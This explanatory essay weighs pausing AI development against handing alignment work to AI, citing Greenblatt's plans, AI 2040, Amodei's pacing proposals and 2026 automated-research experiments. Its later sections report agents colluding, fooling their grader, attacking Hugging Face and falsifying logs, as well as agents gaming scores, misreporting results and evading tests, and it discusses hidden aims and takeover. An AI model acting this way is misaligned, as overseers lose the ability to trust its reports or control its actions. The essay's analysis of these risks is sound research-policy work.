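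Dai would give humanity a long time to correct its faults before it builds anything so powerful. He is hopeful because he thinks people have made progress on such problems over the centuries, though he can't explain how, and he accepts that the process may fail. His plan also relies on the same flawed people to run the pause, but they could change their minds, and a bad handoff might take away that chance.

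An AI with good judgement might itself recommend a pause, a possibility Dai considers in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (February 2026). An aligned AI of roughly human ability might realise it didn't know how to build a safe successor, and help people arrange a worldwide stop. But if the AI were misaligned, making it a better strategist would only make it better at taking over.

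The company in charge would still have to take the advice. Greenblatt gives the example of leaders who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk of AI takeover, than a 20% chance of building it with no risk of takeover. An honest AI might also tell a company that it had been reckless, which would give the company a reason to train the AI to be less honest.

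### The problem of hidden aims

Developers may be unable to prove that an AI has no hidden aims before they put it in charge. Greenblatt mostly treats such scheming as a separate problem, so his 90% figure isn't an estimate of the chance that a handoff would succeed today. He thinks schemers account for most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months to spare, and that ruling them out is most of the difficulty in becoming, say, 95% confident that a handoff would go well.

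Handing alignment to a weaker AI makes scheming less likely, but developers still can't confirm that the AI isn't scheming. After the handover it would have the power to do things like build a smarter successor or direct a government's policy, and developers can't safely give it that kind of power in a test. The AI could argue that it is trustworthy, but Greenblatt would discount the argument because a schemer would make it too. Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic, guessing that people will be able to check whether they have solved alignment fairly soon after advanced AI arrives, and writes that in 500 years we will either know or be dead. That may be true, but a developer has to decide whether to hand over alignment before finding out.

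Greenblatt compares the handoff with what would happen otherwise. If a less careful company were about to build something worse, he thinks it could make sense to hand over alignment even to an AI that was probably scheming. That choice is reasonable only for a developer who can't get more time, and a pause is meant to provide that time.

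## The case for slowing down first and handing over later

Greenblatt would hand over early if he had to, but he would rather have more time first. Several detailed plans for advanced AI also call for more time, and they treat a pause and a handoff as stages of one process. Developers slow down, use the time to learn how to align AI and whether they have succeeded, and hand over once they have good reason to trust the result. AI does a growing share of the research during the slowdown. The time available depends on who is willing to slow down. A treaty between the United States and China might buy ten years, while a cautious company acting alone might have only a few months.

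A plan like this combines the risks of both approaches, since the slowdown may collapse and the AI may still be untrustworthy at the end of it. Its supporters are betting that a slowdown with a foreseeable end is easier to keep up than a permanent halt, and that a handoff is safer after years of preparation than after weeks.

### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

Greenblatt described a range of such plans in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He ordered them by political will, meaning how much governments and companies would give up for safety, and added a Plan E for a world where hardly anyone is trying.

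| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while capability rises slowly |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Concentrate on safety while the country is ahead |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then hand over quickly |
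| D | A small team inside a company | Little or none | Get what safety research they can out of AI and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to create political will |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. These are one researcher's judgements, since there are no past AI takeovers to calculate a rate from. Someone who thinks alignment is much harder or easier would give very different numbers.

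The gap between 7% and 75% also reflects more than extra time, because a world in which the great powers cooperate for a decade would probably have more careful companies and better-funded safety research too. A company that cared nothing for safety might waste ten extra years. The figures cover only the risk of AI takeover. Anyone comparing Plan A with a quick handoff would also have to count the risk that countries fight over an agreement, or that whoever enforces it becomes a tyrant.

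Plan A has the lowest risk, but Greenblatt also considered how likely each level of political will was, and concluded that people working on AI safety should mostly try to improve Plans C and D. Those plans depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. He expected a handoff under Plan C to be "janky", or hastily put together. In his scheme, then, less political will leaves developers less time to prepare for a handoff without making one less likely.

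### The decade bought by AI 2040

Nine months later Greenblatt and five co-authors published *AI 2040*, which recommends Plan A to governments. This is compatible with Greenblatt's earlier advice, which was about what safety researchers should prepare for, not what governments should do. They present the plan as a story with dates because they think most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. They stress that they are recommending the deal, not predicting it.

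In the AI 2040 story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race towards it. Public demand for a deal grows as people see alarming new models and fear for their jobs. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a forum post about the plan, describes governments first making a crude temporary agreement and then turning it into a lasting one. According to a blogger's *Executive summary*, each country declares its computing infrastructure, then the whole world stops training new models for a time, and after long negotiations training resumes under shared rules. The plan therefore includes a real pause, but most of its ten years are a slowdown.

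The central rule, "total research transparency", requires companies to publish all their AI research, including their algorithms. Governments can then see what every developer is doing and enforce limits on it. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, so none of them gains much by rushing ahead. The countries also deliberately ensure that each could destroy the others' AI computing power, so that they deter one another as nuclear powers do.

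The authors want many companies at the frontier partly because they fear what people would do with aligned AI. If one company built superintelligence first and its AI obeyed it, a handful of people, or even one person, would control the world's only superintelligences for some months and might be able to take over the world. A technically perfect handoff inside one company wouldn't remove that danger, and Greenblatt's estimates of takeover by AI don't include it.

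According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, the world spends the added decade solving alignment, spreading the power of AI widely and keeping the process reversible. Daily life still changes enormously, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans are in paid work. In a footnote to the scenario, the AI Futures Project estimates that average real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, even though governments strictly limit AI progress and robot production. People share in this wealth through a "Citizen's Dividend".

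For several years before superintelligence, then, people would live alongside AI that could do most of their jobs. This makes the decade more promising than ten years of research by humans alone, which Kokotajlo doubts would be enough. Researchers could study systems close in ability to the ones they feared, and those systems could help a great deal with the research. Society would also gain some experience of relying on AI before depending on it for everything.

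The story ends with superintelligence in 2040, built by companies in several countries that have advanced together. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised its authors' view as being that people can't stave off superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. They also expect any treaty to weaken eventually, so they would use the time while it lasts. That is reasonable if a decade of AI-assisted research is enough to solve alignment. If the problem needs forty years, the treaty may lapse with the work unfinished, and publishing all the research will have given many more developers the means to continue AI development.

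One critic in the AI Futures Project discussion thought that publishing AI research was exactly the wrong policy. He feared that researchers would find a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that controlling the world's data centres would then do little good. He proposed restricting advanced research to people with security clearances, with Chinese officials always present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. One author replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was and whether developers' safety arguments were sound.

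Another participant pointed out that under the critic's scheme both governments would learn of the efficient method, and either could then use it in secret. The critic accepted that this would be very bad. He put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95% even if only the two governments had the method. He hoped secrecy would delay the discovery. Secrecy might give alignment researchers longer to work, but it would make the agreement more fragile once someone found the method. AI 2040 tries to hold back progress in methods and relies more on growth in computing power, a choice that matters most if the deal ends suddenly.

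Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote AI 2040, does not claim that the team has found the best strategy. In *Plan A*, written the day after the scenario was published, Larsen (2026) said they still had "tons of uncertainty" about it. He asked for rival plans worked out in similar detail, since a plan that nobody has tried to write as a story may hide difficulties just as large. AI 2040 has attracted many specific objections partly because it is so detailed.

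### When a company should spend its lead

Without a treaty or government help, a careful company can rely only on its lead over competitors. Greenblatt and Larsen cover this situation in what they call a very rough draft of an alignment roadmap, written to accompany AI 2040. They assume that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead and will slow down for several months if it has to. Even then, they write, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result, and their advice is meant to make the best of a bad position.

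A company can use each month of its lead only once, so the timing of a pause matters. Greenblatt and Larsen would normally continue until AI reached the minimum capability needed for a handoff, then pause. AI at this level could automate both AI development and the ongoing work of keeping AI safe, if people also aligned it and perhaps improved a few specific skills. The company would use the pause to make the AI trustworthy enough to take over this work.

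The argument for waiting until the threshold to pause is that AI helps safety research more as it improves. Suppose a company can pause for at most four months (the figures here are invented). If AI currently makes its safety researchers one and a half times as productive, pausing now yields six months' worth of work. If AI at the threshold makes them five times as productive, pausing then yields twenty months' worth. The researchers would also be studying the kind of system they planned to put in charge, so they would not have to guess whether findings from a weaker one still applied.

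Making AI more capable than the threshold would add danger without adding much useful research. Greenblatt and Larsen expect that, until the handoff, research will move only as fast as people can understand it.

The company shouldn't use its entire lead before the handoff, because the AI will need some of that time to align its own successors or to find an alignment method cheap enough for competitors to adopt. A company with a six-month lead might pause for five months and leave the last month for the AI.

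Greenblatt and Larsen describe several situations in which the company should slow down sooner:

- It may be unable to reach the threshold without a serious risk of losing control of its AI on the way. They would still accept some of this risk in exchange for more time at the threshold, where they think time is worth most.
- It may have an unusually large lead, and so be able to stop early and still have months to spare when it reaches the threshold.
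- Its security may be poor. If Chinese developers advance mainly by obtaining American models and methods, slowing down in the United States slows them too, and an early slowdown costs almost nothing.

In the last case, they suggest that American companies could coordinate and move only as fast as China would by itself. There might never be a distinct pause, but the companies would gain time throughout the most dangerous period. This works only if security is bad and Chinese developers depend on the leaks. A company that was wrong about either would be giving away its lead.

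A company could also let its competitors overtake it, put all its resources into safety and offer them the results. This would show governments that it took the danger seriously. But Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that chief executives would agree to this, and the companies that pulled ahead might ignore its advice. Both are more hopeful about using AI labour to gain time in other ways, such as building tools for checking international agreements or demonstrating dangers to governments. This might let a company that began with a few months move from Plan C to Plan B or even Plan A.

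They think a company needs to slow down more than it would like to, and then hand over to AI sooner and more deliberately. They expect real companies to do nearly the reverse. Executives will push capability past the threshold to stay ahead, and they will put off a formal handoff to keep people involved. The work will then become too fast for those people to follow, and AI will be in charge without anyone having checked that it was ready.

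### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Amodei runs one of the few companies whose lead over competitors gives it room to slow down. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He gave two reasons for changing his mind.

One was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He thought this process, called *recursive self-improvement*, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems it produced. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the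 group could succeed, and the swarm tried to break into the system that graded its performance.

Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Since similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, he thought every frontier company should act as if this incident had been its own.

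He proposed three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the way the company trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
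2. *Coordination among democracies.* Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement would be legally difficult without government support.
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with evaluators. Under the plan, evaluators let outsiders confirm that a company is keeping its promise to slow down. They don't slow development by themselves, but without that confirmation the other two steps would depend on trusting companies to keep their word.

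Amodei said that pacing doesn't mean halting model training or technical progress. He went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first or the world to lose its benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed that. He didn't say in that passage what evidence would change his mind, which makes the promise hard to rely on.

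He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies use the time for alignment. Like Belrose, he thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense, and he compares studying alignment on the models of that time to studying human psychology in bacteria. He says current models offer an almost endless supply of insight into what goes wrong and how to build AI well.

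The November essay also turned the general idea into five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block training as well as release. Embedded evaluators would be compulsory. The other two principles concern speed. One would prevent full recursive self-improvement, for example by making companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and the other would moderate the pace of the whole industry. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quoted Amodei's proposal to block models that reach certain capability thresholds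 "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

Anthropic has begun a small slowdown on its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research into making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that safety and security researchers can use the model during the wait, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait could also grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

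If a company produced such a model every six months, 14 days would be about 8% of the cycle and 90 days about half of it. The actual delay would be shorter, because research could continue with older models. But a fixed wait matters more as development speeds up. If AI cut the cycle to one month, even 14 days would be nearly half of it. The rule also gives safety researchers the newest AI before anyone else, which helps because most AI labour at Anthropic has gone to capability research.

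Anthropic also put off training its next model from November until at least January, to improve alignment and to protect its models better against theft. Parekh reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, and that it has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments. He points out that six weeks is a long delay when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. AI 2040 said in July that the leader in the race was unlikely to slow down alone to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's delay is some evidence against that, though it is far shorter than Plan C would require.

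Amodei's plan is much vaguer than Greenblatt's about the later stage. Amodei says only that developers must pursue recursive self-improvement very carefully, "if at all", and none of the three steps in the September essay puts AI in charge. The steps could lead to a well-prepared handoff, or to AI that stays under human direction for as long as people can keep it there.

### Why sceptics expect the agreement to fail

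All three versions work better if competitors slow down too. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic believed a credible slowdown would require several well-funded developers in different countries to stop on the same terms, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called this an extremely complex kind of arms control.

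A reader of AI 2040 argued in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement that the plan relies on national leaders accepting, by 2028, that AI companies are racing towards superintelligence and that this is inseparable from relations with China. Most politicians, he wrote, see AI and China as unrelated subjects. If they did come to believe in superintelligence, he expected them to take over the companies rather than leave something so dangerous in private hands. There might still be a deal with China in that case, but there would not be the dozens of independent companies that AI 2040 relies on to spread power.

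Amodei's first two steps don't need China's consent. He would combine rules at home with measures to keep China behind, such as blocking its access to advanced chips and foreign data centres, and protecting American models from theft. This could give democratic countries time to slow down even if global talks failed. It might also make those talks harder, since China would be negotiating with countries deliberately holding it back. At home, he accepts that voluntary promises aren't enough, because one company that breaks its promise can put the public at risk. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to letting the industry police itself.

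The harm from a failed slowdown depends on the kind of slowdown. A company that pauses for six weeks and sees nobody follow has lost six weeks. A country that had joined AI 2040's deal would have published its methods and let competitors catch up. If the deal then collapsed, no careful company would still have a lead, so Plan C might no longer be available. Each side's ability to destroy the other's computing power is supposed to discourage breaking the deal, but it would also make a collapse more dangerous.

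### Why halt advocates think it still ends in trusting AI

Supporters of a halt object that slowing down first still ends in a handover. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) uses "handoverism" for plans to let AI take charge. He argues that not building superintelligence is the only alternative he knows of that neither involves something worse nor is too unstable to last. He thinks most AI company leaders know that people don't want a handover but have nothing better to offer, so they talk vaguely about democracy and hope that someone, perhaps with the help of wiser AI, will work out the rest.

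This is a fair criticism of Amodei's essays, in which he writes much more about the pace of development than about who will be in charge at the end. It applies less to Greenblatt, who accepts that AI will take over alignment work and tries to set out the conditions for handing it over. But one of his conditions is that the AI has no hidden aims, and even ten more years of testing might not establish that.

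Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and competition for staff and customers makes the others copy them. He admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's safety standards are still "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, so the company is drawing others into a dangerous race in return for practices that won't be good enough at the end of it. Mowshowitz agrees with several of Amodei's legislative proposals, including that states should remain free to pass stricter laws.

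The critic who wanted AI research kept secret doubted that any amount of supervision would help while companies kept developing AI as they do now. He put the chance that this would end in extinction or a lasting loss of human control at 98%. Someone who agrees with him will see little benefit in delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, apart from ten more years in which someone might find a better idea. Greenblatt's 7% for Plan A is based on the opposite expectation, that years of work on increasingly capable AI would teach researchers most of what they need to know.

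## How much alignment research a pause would produce

If researchers learned nothing during a pause, the handoff that followed would be as dangerous as before. How much they would learn depends partly on how hard alignment is, which nobody can measure yet. It also depends on what they would have available to work with, and experiments from 2026 give some evidence about that.

During a pause, researchers might have no help from AI, though most proposals would let them use models up to the level AI had reached when the pause began. Some questions might need a stronger model than the rules let anyone build.

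### People working without AI

Few supporters of a pause would take existing AI assistants away from alignment researchers. Some researchers might still choose not to use them, because they distrust the assistants or because they think, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that solving alignment requires smarter people.

Researchers could still study AI without using it to do the research. They could examine what happens inside existing models, or deliberately train a small model to misbehave and see whether their tests catch it. They could also work on theory, which developers have mostly put aside. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay on aligning the first AI systems with expert-level abilities, explains why. A definitive understanding of alignment "could easily take many years", and competition makes companies unlikely to wait. The essay instead recommends trial and error, in which developers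 would train a model, check it with many independent tests, and go back and retrain it whenever a test found a fault.

A long pause would remove the competitive reason for neglecting theory, but it would not make the theory any easier. A pause of a year or two would probably end before theoretical work produced useful results.

### What existing models can teach

Belrose argued in 2023 that alignment research stalls when researchers have no new models to study. Amodei also thinks a pause that year would have achieved little, because the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception, manipulation, cheating or cyberattacks. In his view, researchers trying to learn how to prevent such behaviour had almost nothing to observe.

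Researchers now have plenty of AI misbehavior to study. In 2026 AI agents cheated on tests, attacked outside computer systems and tried to falsify records of their actions. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that their promising research directions far outnumber the people available to pursue them. If that is typical, alignment researchers would have enough work for some time if a pause started today.

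A developer could repeat Amodei's argument every few years, though. In 2029 someone could say that the 2026 models were too primitive for anyone to learn from them about the systems that mattered, and that a pause should wait one more generation. Belrose may still be right about a long freeze. Nobody has tried one, so nobody knows how many years researchers could study the present models before they stopped learning much.

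### AI agents on problems with a score

Frozen models would give people much more labour for alignment research. How useful that labour would be depends on the problem. AI agents have done best on problems where a program can score the result.

Wen and colleagues gave agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, which stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A small model labels examples, such as which of two chatbot replies is better, and gets many of them wrong. A larger model learns from these labels. The researcher has to make the larger model perform as well as if the labels had been correct, and the score is the share of the gap that a method closes:

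*gap recovered = (result achieved − small model's result) ÷ (result with correct labels − small model's result)*

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time and the larger one would reach 80% with correct labels (the figures are invented). A method that gets the larger model to 75% scores 0.75, because it closes 15 of the 20 percentage points between 60% and 80%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents designed their own experiments, shared their findings on a forum, and did better when each started from a different research direction.

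The methods didn't always work on other tasks and models. The researchers tried two of them on mathematics and programming problems. One worked on both, and the other failed on programming. They also tried one of the best methods on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, though they suspect they set up that test badly. The agents also looked for shortcuts. In the mathematics version, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one, so they could score well without solving the problem of supervision.

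*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude agents worked on ten known faults in small models, including deception, obeying disguised harmful requests, and agreeing with users who are wrong. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, repeatedly proposing a training method, trying it for about half an hour and sending the result to a separate program for scoring. For all ten faults, the leading method also reduced the fault on a test the agents never saw. The methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

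For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each devising methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people submitted ideas, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a person cost $150 an hour, so a project could afford to have agents try many things that people would never have time to try.

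Chen and colleagues also used an agent to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the model scored close to the released version on the same ten faults. This is better evidence of practical value than the Sonnet 4 result, although a model can do well on ten known faults and still have others.

In both experiments people had first decided what to measure. Chen and colleagues found that when agents aimed at a single test, their improvements didn't carry over to others, so each fault needed several good tests. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studied how new tests are created, found that people were still crucial, especially for coming up with ideas. Wen and colleagues likewise expect designing tests to become the main bottleneck. During a pause, then, people might spend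 most of their time working out how to detect faults and leave agents to search for fixes.

### Research that nobody can score automatically

Much alignment research can't be scored reliably. A program can count how often a model agrees with a false statement, but no test yet shows whether a model has hidden aims. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research is most dangerous on problems like this, because people may fail to notice its mistakes.

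In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. One paper concerned the personalities that language models adopt and how well people can control them, a topic close to alignment. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of AI use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. Each paper's original authors then reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

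The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and left more than half their budget for AI use unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times and never recommended accepting one, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went much the same way. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but Kirgis and colleagues thought the poor quality was unmistakable.

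Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found similar problems when it asked models to invent a training technique. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing each on specialised chips, and compared their results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, the better model achieved 15% of that technique's improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, despite writing in their notes that this would inflate the result. Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them.

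Newer models have improved, but not enough to work alone. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November on tasks from Epoch's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about equally on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would matter a great deal after a handoff, when AI would be judging AI research.

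A score of 82% may overstate how much work the AI saves, because someone still has to find the mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the test in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, which Astra reported as a discovery about the models. An experienced researcher would probably catch such an error quickly. A team with thousands of agents would need many such researchers or have to let AI do the checking.

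Greenblatt's description of current models fits these results. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, he said that the models can match mediocre machine-learning researchers, but that mediocre research isn't very helpful. He thinks that they mainly lack experimental "taste", a sense of which experiments and training methods are likely to work, and that their taste is improving.

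A freeze would give up that improvement. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much would be lost. METR randomly assigned people to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 while they tried to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. If all alignment research were like this task, a pause that froze AI at Opus 4.6 would have had to nearly double the available time just to make up for the weaker assistant. The loss may be smaller for work that depends on judgement, where newer models' gains are less obvious, but one pilot study isn't enough to establish that.

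### Whether researchers can trust the help

The agents in these experiments sometimes cheated, but usually in ways that the researchers could find. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and some hid a step that broke the rules. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that current research agents were not good enough at finding this kind of cheating, which is a problem for any plan to have AI check AI.

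The most serious known case is the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which helped change Amodei's mind. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating it, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Because of an error, many had been given an impossible task, and they began working together to fool the program that graded them. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grading worked, even though they recognised that this was outside their assigned task.

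Agents also researched how to alter the records of their own actions. The investigators found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Researchers who rely on such records to supervise AI would have to allow for the chance that some are false.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company judged their behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Anthropic was assessing its own models, so this finding carries less weight than one by outside investigators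 would.

In April, before any of this became public, Greenblatt published an essay called *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. The agents in the July incident seem to have been trying to get a passing grade, so the incident doesn't prove that they had a long-term plan to gain power. In the podcast interview, Greenblatt and the host debated at length whether this sort of cheating would lead much more capable systems to attempt a takeover. But an AI can do bad alignment research without planning a takeover. If it is trying to make its work look successful and nobody can tell whether the work is sound, it may produce a convincing safety report for an unsafe successor.

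This evidence makes an early handoff look riskier than it did a year earlier. In 2025, *Putting up Bumpers* could still state that developers had "not yet failed badly at alignment", and it expected early expert-level systems to behave well partly because existing ones did. But the agents of July 2026 ignored limits they understood, and the models in Epoch's tests misreported their own results. Greenblatt's conditions for a handoff include that the AI accepts human control and works honestly on questions nobody can score, and current models don't reliably do either.

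Researchers can study the same failures during a pause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar cases. Investigators could learn still more by removing parts of the training data and seeing how the behaviour changes. This involves training a model again, so a pause that banned every large training run could prevent it, while a rule against exceeding today's capabilities would not.

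People would struggle to do such studies without AI. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and said they relied heavily on "often-unreliable AI agents" to analyse them. They used roughly $400,000 worth of AI services. A pause would give them time to check more of the analysis by hand and to repeat it with models from different companies, which might not make the same mistakes.

Developers have already begun to use what they learned. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. But a test becomes less informative if developers keep retraining models until they pass it. *Putting up Bumpers* explains that each round of finding a fault, retraining and testing again slightly favours models that can evade the tests. Developers might repeat this thousands of times without much harm if they have several very good and varied tests, but a handful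 of rounds could be too many if they have only two or three weak ones. A pause allows many more rounds, so researchers would need to spend part of it inventing new tests, and they would need to keep some tests in reserve.

### Questions that need a stronger model

A freeze of any length couldn't show whether an alignment method works on a much more capable AI. *Putting up Bumpers* predicts that its strategy will become less effective once AI is far better than people at reasoning. Existing training methods would probably work less well, and an AI that knew more about safety research than any human might get around tests in ways no human tester had imagined. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators of the July incident called it a "major warning shot" that might be the last. If more capable agents hid their cooperation better, developers would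 have fewer obvious failures to learn from.

Researchers can imitate part of the problem with the models they have. In weak-to-strong supervision, a small model stands in for the human and a larger one for the smarter AI. The researchers can measure how well the larger model did because they know the right answers, which nobody would have with an AI that surpassed every human expert. Researchers can also develop a method on one model and try it on a larger one, as Chen and colleagues did, but every model available would still be below the level at which the pause began.

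During a slowdown, researchers could test a method better by predicting how it would perform on a slightly stronger model, then building that model and checking the prediction. Repeated successes would be a reason to trust the method on the next model.

A complete freeze could make a handoff unnecessary only if people, helped by today's models, worked out how to align much stronger AI without testing the solution on such a system. Yudkowsky and Soares hope enhanced researchers could do something close to this, but few others think it likely. Greenblatt's 7% estimate for Plan A doesn't apply to a freeze, because AI capability keeps rising under that plan.

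## Whether capabilities would jump when a pause ends

Since a pause leaves some questions about stronger AI unanswered, most plans expect development to resume eventually. Whether capabilities would then jump, as Belrose feared in 2023, depends on how much chips and methods improve during the pause and how quickly developers could use those improvements.

### Two kinds of overhang

A *compute overhang* builds up when companies keep making and improving chips while a rule limits how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. Suppose the largest permitted training run needs a tenth of the chips a company owns. On the day the limit ends, the company can start a run ten times as large without buying more chips.

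An *algorithmic overhang* is a stock of better methods that nobody has yet used in a large training run. During a pause, researchers might find better ways to select training data or structure a neural network, and test them on small models. Once the pause ended, they could combine all of these methods in one large run. Gains from chips and methods multiply, so a tenfold gain in each would have the same effect as a hundredfold increase in compute.

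An algorithmic overhang can also build up in parts of training that a rule doesn't cover. In *pretraining*, the first stage, a model learns to predict text, and in *reinforcement learning*, which comes later, it practises tasks and learns from its scores. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models that were about equally good at predicting text. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning and give them time to look for better training methods. This is one reason Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wants any such limit to come with other measures.

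If two years of progress arrived in a single step, researchers would lose the chance to test their alignment methods on the models in between. *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 analysis by the research group AI Impacts, adds that safety researchers' time is most valuable shortly before AI becomes very dangerous, because by then they have strong models to study and a clearer idea of what they are dealing with. Governments and auditors would also lose time to prepare.

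A jump would also make it harder to plan a handoff. If a developer's first model after a pause were far more capable than its last model before the pause, the developer could go straight past the minimum capability at which Greenblatt would hand alignment over to AI.

### How large the jump could be

Suppose that each year a dollar buys *g* times as much computing, and that better methods divide the compute needed for a given result by *a*. If a pause stops only large training runs, then after *t* years a developer with the same budget could train a model that would previously have taken many times more compute:

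*largest jump = (g × a)^t*

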